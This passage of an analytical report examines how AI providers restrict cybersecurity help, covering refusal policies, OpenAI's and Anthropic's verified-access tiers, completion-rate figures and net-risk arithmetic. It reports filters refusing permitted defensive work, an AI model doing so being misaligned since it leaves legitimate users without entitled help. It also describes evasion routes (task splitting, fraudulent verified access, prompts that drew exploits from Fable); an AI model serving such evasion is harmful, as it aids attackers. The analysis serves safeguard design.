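| Refuse everyone | Raises the refusal rates for defenders and attackers | Where refused defenders finish their work, and how many stop asking |
| Transfer to an older model | Raises the recovered value share but lowers the removed harm share | How many users finish on the older model, and how many leave after the transfer |
| Decide by content | Shifts refusals towards the tasks that help attackers most | Refusal rates by task, and attacks split into harmless-looking parts |
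| Verify users | Lowers the refusal rate for approved defenders, and for any attacker who gets in | How much of the refused work members account for, what stays blocked, and misuse by members |
| Answer and monitor | Removes refusals, and lowers the harm per malicious session if the provider acts in time | Time from the first harmful answer to a ban, and the harm done by then |

Refusing everyone makes most sense for tasks that are worth little to defenders. Anthropic justifies its prohibited category, which includes ransomware and denial-of-service attacks, on the grounds that attackers gain far more from such help than defenders do. This reasoning doesn't extend to penetration testing.

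A transfer changes net risk less than one might expect. If attackers and defenders do the same work with the same alternatives, the removed harm share $\mu$ is one minus the recovered value share, as before. Without the wider effects, the formula becomes

$$\Delta R = (N_L\, r_L\, v - N_M\, r_M\, h)\,\mu$$

If the older model is a better substitute than anything outside the company, $\mu$ might fall from 60% to 30%. That halves the policy's effect, whether useful or harmful, but can't change its sign. The transfer does better only if defenders get more from the older model than attackers do, perhaps because that model's own safeguards stop the worst requests.

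Monitoring works best against attacks that take time. Under its usage policy, Anthropic can warn, slow down or suspend users it suspects of violations. If an operation does its harm evenly over 20 days, a provider that bans the account on day 5 could prevent up to three-quarters of that harm. A ban doesn't help if the attacker needed only one exploit and already has it.

Providers can also offer finished results instead of direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model. The company's code scanner, Claude Security, therefore runs on Mythos 5 but returns only findings and suggested patches. This keeps most of the value of a code review and is much less useful to an attacker. Penetration testers gain little because they can't ask the scanner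 for an exploit.

### Judging a request by its content

Linder and colleagues propose that models decide whether to refuse a request based on what it would accomplish, regardless of the user's stated purpose. They tested three frontier models with two requests for the same actions, which included searching cloud storage for credentials and deleting the logs. The requests differed only in their opening statements, but the models refused one and complied with the other.

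The table applies their five properties to a harmless example in which a developer asks a model to scan their own small web application for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common security flaws.

| Property | Question | Rating for the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the model carry out? | Minimal |
| Offensive risk | If the user meant harm, how bad could it be? | Low |
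| Technical complexity | How much expertise would a correct answer demonstrate? | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much would the answer improve the user's security? | High |
| Expected frequency | How often do legitimate users ask for this? | High |

The first rating comes from Linder and colleagues, and the other four are estimates for this example. A request to look only for syntax errors would contribute almost nothing to an attack. If the developer also asked for working exploits, the contribution would rise to "meaningful". If the model then had to find and attack other systems, its contribution would be nearly the whole attack.

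*Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary from Irregular, where most of the researchers work, describes a very restrictive policy that allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. This policy would allow the developer's scan, but it might not allow the same scan of a bank's payment system, because a successful attack there would do much more harm, even though the bank needs the scan more.

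Irregular acknowledges two limitations of the approach. Experts currently assign the ratings by hand, so a provider would need to train a classifier to do it, and each request is rated separately, so an attacker can split an operation into harmless-looking pieces. A third limitation matters more to penetration testers, because the ratings depend on a request's technical content and not on whether the user has a contract for the work. A tester who needs an exploit therefore gets the same rating as a criminal who needs one. A provider can use content to decide which requests are dangerous enough to require verification, but it still has to find out who is asking.

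Under its rules for Fable 5, Anthropic aims to allow searches for flaws that other widely available models can find and to block searches for those they can't. This concentrates refusals where attackers have the worst substitutes. The provider has to move the boundary whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out, or it will be refusing defenders help that attackers can easily get elsewhere.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

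OpenAI announced its verified access programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026). The programme is now part of Daybreak, the company's set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers mainly defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, while Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research.

Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, as can companies and governments. A company's application has to come from an administrator. OpenAI's help page describes Red as available only to approved businesses, with a few individual exceptions, whereas in August OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals. The help page gives no target time for OpenAI's decisions.

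Approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of a customer's requests, so customers have to arrange that separately. They may test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it, but they can't pass their access on to clients. Some safeguards remain in both tiers.

What approval changes depends on the model. In December 2026, the position is roughly as follows.

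| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

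An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets relaxed safeguards only on models older than the current ones. For that person, verified access is rather like being moved to an older model, so a study should record which model they used, not just that they had approval.

### Completion rates for advanced requests

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the biggest published difference between standard and verified access. In August, it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model built on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to refuse less and to do specialised security work. OpenAI measured how often its models responded to requests for exploit chains, ways around authentication and other advanced offensive tasks.

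| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The 1.5% and 95% figures are quoted correctly but are easy to misread. The test measures whether a model responds, not whether its exploit works, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests. One published example asks for a program that bypasses the password protection on a Mac and decrypts browser cookies, with no mention of permission. Many penetration testers ask for less alarming things, so the 98.5% refusal rate implied by the first figure doesn't apply to them.

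The small difference between 1.5% and 2.0% may be the most useful result for a provider. Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model declined nearly every request anyway because OpenAI had trained it to. A provider that wants to help penetration testers has to change the model as well as the filters.

GPT-5.6 Sol declined 98% of advanced requests in one test, but it can build exploits. With Blue access, it did best of OpenAI's models on the company's standard run of the exploit test ExploitBench. The setting probably explains much of the difference, as it may in the earlier studies where agents working on small, well-defined steps met few refusals.

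These rates describe August's models and can't be carried over to GPT-6.2 Astra or to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November to a small group of Red customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI raised its cybersecurity rating from High to Critical. Verified access to such a model is worth more to a defender and to anyone who gets it by fraud. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. That training addresses mistakes by the model but not a dishonest customer.

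### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic ran two access programmes until October 2026. Project Glasswing let organisations that secure critical software use Claude Mythos, and an earlier Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted teams. Anthropic then merged them into a single programme with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). By December, all three tiers included Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

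| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Penetration testing, red-teaming, exploit development | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, vetted with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
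| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

These terms come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic also warns members that its filters may block work their tier allows.

Members have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so only organisations with an exemption can join the programme through it.

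Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A consultancy that tests clients' systems, as most penetration testing firms do, needs a second approval for each service it offers, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Even if Anthropic met both targets, the firm would wait about three weeks from its first application. OpenCode sought verified access during an attack, when a wait that long would have made the access useless.

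The Defense tier also shows a change in how Anthropic handles mistaken blocks. It covers incident response and malware analysis, which Anthropic classed as benign in July. Verification is a practical remedy while the filters are inaccurate, but defenders must apply for help that Anthropic never meant to withhold.

The available admission figures mostly concern Glasswing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the program began with about 50 participants and added 150 in June. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that existing members will move into the Specialized tier. If all 200 moved with 25 users each, the tier would hold 5,000 people. For OpenAI, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names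 partners such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco, which can build the models into products, but this list doesn't show how many members there are. Calculating an admission rate would also require the number of applicants and rejections.

Glasswing's results suggest that access is valuable. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to the Reuters report. But that total doesn't show how many they would have found with a standard or open-weight model, which the net risk estimate requires.

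With both companies, a team's access can start later than its approval. A business customer's administrator has to switch on Daybreak for users, who may then have to switch it on for each request. On Anthropic's enterprise and developer accounts, an administrator must assign the access. A study that compares approved teams with waiting ones should therefore start from the day the relaxed safeguards took effect. Otherwise it will count some refusals under standard safeguards as failures of verified access.

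### Complaints and the providers' reasons

The engineer behind the techtipsy post objected to the wait, the identity check and the loss of data-retention exemptions, and finished the job with open-weight models hosted in the European Union, using one of them, GLM-5.3, to confirm the flaw and help fix it. The filter had blocked work that Anthropic's policy permits. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) notes that the company's rules expressly allow research on one's own systems, and that the post gathered over 500 points on the forum Hacker News.

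Some of the objections are stronger than others. Anthropic does require a government-issued photo ID from individual applicants and may ask for a live selfie. The wait was a fair complaint in October, when the company aimed to answer within seven business days, but by December its target for the Defense tier had fallen to two days. The claim about data retention is too broad, since some organisations can keep an exemption. The engineer also moved to a hosted model, so another company still received the data.

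Other applicants had an easier time. van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes how Opus 5.5's safeguards stopped a session in September and passed it to Opus 4.8. Van de Meer went through verification the same day. A red-teamer writing in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) got approval in April after a few days. Both applied under the older programme, and neither account shows how long a typical applicant waited.

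The red-teamer complained mainly that Anthropic enforced its limits inconsistently after approval. Claude Code produced material that the approval email had said would remain off limits. Defenders have also had legitimate work refused after approval. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was restricted to approved users, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and OpenAI acknowledged that researchers kept running into refusals. A provider should therefore measure how often it blocks allowed work by approved users and how often it lets them do prohibited work.

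Verification rules can also exclude legitimate testers whose firms are small. To join Anthropic's Red Team tier, a testing firm needs a recognised accreditation, a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw, or similar proof. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A skilled tester who has just started a one-person consultancy therefore can't qualify without the accreditation, credit or similar proof.

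An applicant's country can also affect whether it gets access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. The document names no countries, so applicants can't tell in advance whether their location will count against them. Hugging Face's Delangue objected to selection in general, writing after the intrusion that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need more powerful models.

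The providers respond that they can't tell who is asking from a request alone. Anthropic says its generally available models block most cyber work to limit what attackers can do, while verification gives defenders the best tools. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

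The same reasoning applies to data retention. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. A team testing its own website can reasonably accept that trade, but an incident responder handling a client's stolen records may be unable to, and would then need a local model even if approval took only an hour.

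### How much verification could recover

The earlier example of a million sessions shows how good the vetting has to be. The strict filter costs defenders 99,000 units. It also refuses 6,000 malicious sessions, preventing 40 of the 100 units of harm that AI would add to each. Suppose verified members account for half of the refused legitimate sessions, and the model then answers 90% of their requests. The cost to defenders falls by

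$$99{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 44{,}550$$

Each malicious session that gets through on a verified account restores 40 units of harm. The programme therefore lowers net risk if fewer than about 1,110 such sessions get through, or 19% of the malicious sessions the filter refuses, so even fairly poor vetting could be good enough.

If members also get a stronger model, vetting has to be much better. Suppose that model adds 500 units of harm to a malicious session instead of 100. An attacker who gets in would do 440 units more harm than after a refusal, so about 100 such sessions, under 2% of those refused, would cancel the same gain. Defenders would benefit from the stronger model too, which would raise the limit somewhat, but the calculation still supports providers' demands for more proof and better protection against stolen accounts at higher tiers. From 15 December 2026, for example,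 even Anthropic's Defense tier stops accepting long-lived API keys.

Which defenders a programme admits matters as much as how many. In the version of the example that separated routine work from penetration tests, the tests accounted for 9% of the refused sessions but 94% of the loss to defenders. A programme that admitted everyone doing routine work but no penetration testers would recover less than 6% of the loss. Both companies set their strictest conditions for offensive work, and individuals normally can't apply for access to do it. A provider could therefore report thousands of approved defenders while most of the loss from its refusals remained. It should publish approvals and waiting times by tier, and the share of refused work that each tier covers.

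### Who should control access

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, argued that restricting defenders while attackers can use capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage" (Soni and Singh). He expects the gap to widen as open-weight models improve.

The first part of that argument is plausible if attackers can switch more easily than defenders. The prediction that the disadvantage will grow is less certain, because better open-weight models help refused defenders as well as attackers. It grows only if defenders are slower to use those models, perhaps because a client forbids Chinese software or the team lacks the hardware.

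Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the financial firm Robert W. Baird, agreed that the guardrails give competitors an opening but argued against removing them. He wants the American companies to replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation", meaning different levels of access for different users. OpenAI had been doing a version of this since February, so the disagreement is largely about how many defenders such programmes reach and how quickly.

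In a separate dispute in June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the US government to reverse its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to SC Media, the letter was addressed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories included security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and that they argued the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers.

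Nearly 150 people eventually signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The government had acted partly because Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable write proofs of concept. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings and said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. She also argued that no fix could prevent this without making the model less useful to defenders.

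The letter is evidence of what prominent defenders think, but it doesn't measure how many of them changed models. The dispute is still relevant to the choice between refusal and verified access. The signatories were concerned about a rule from outside the company, and Axios reports that experts feared AI companies might remove useful security abilities altogether to avoid punishment. Verification can only relax limits on abilities a model still has, so approving a penetration tester would not help if the company had trained those abilities out of its models.
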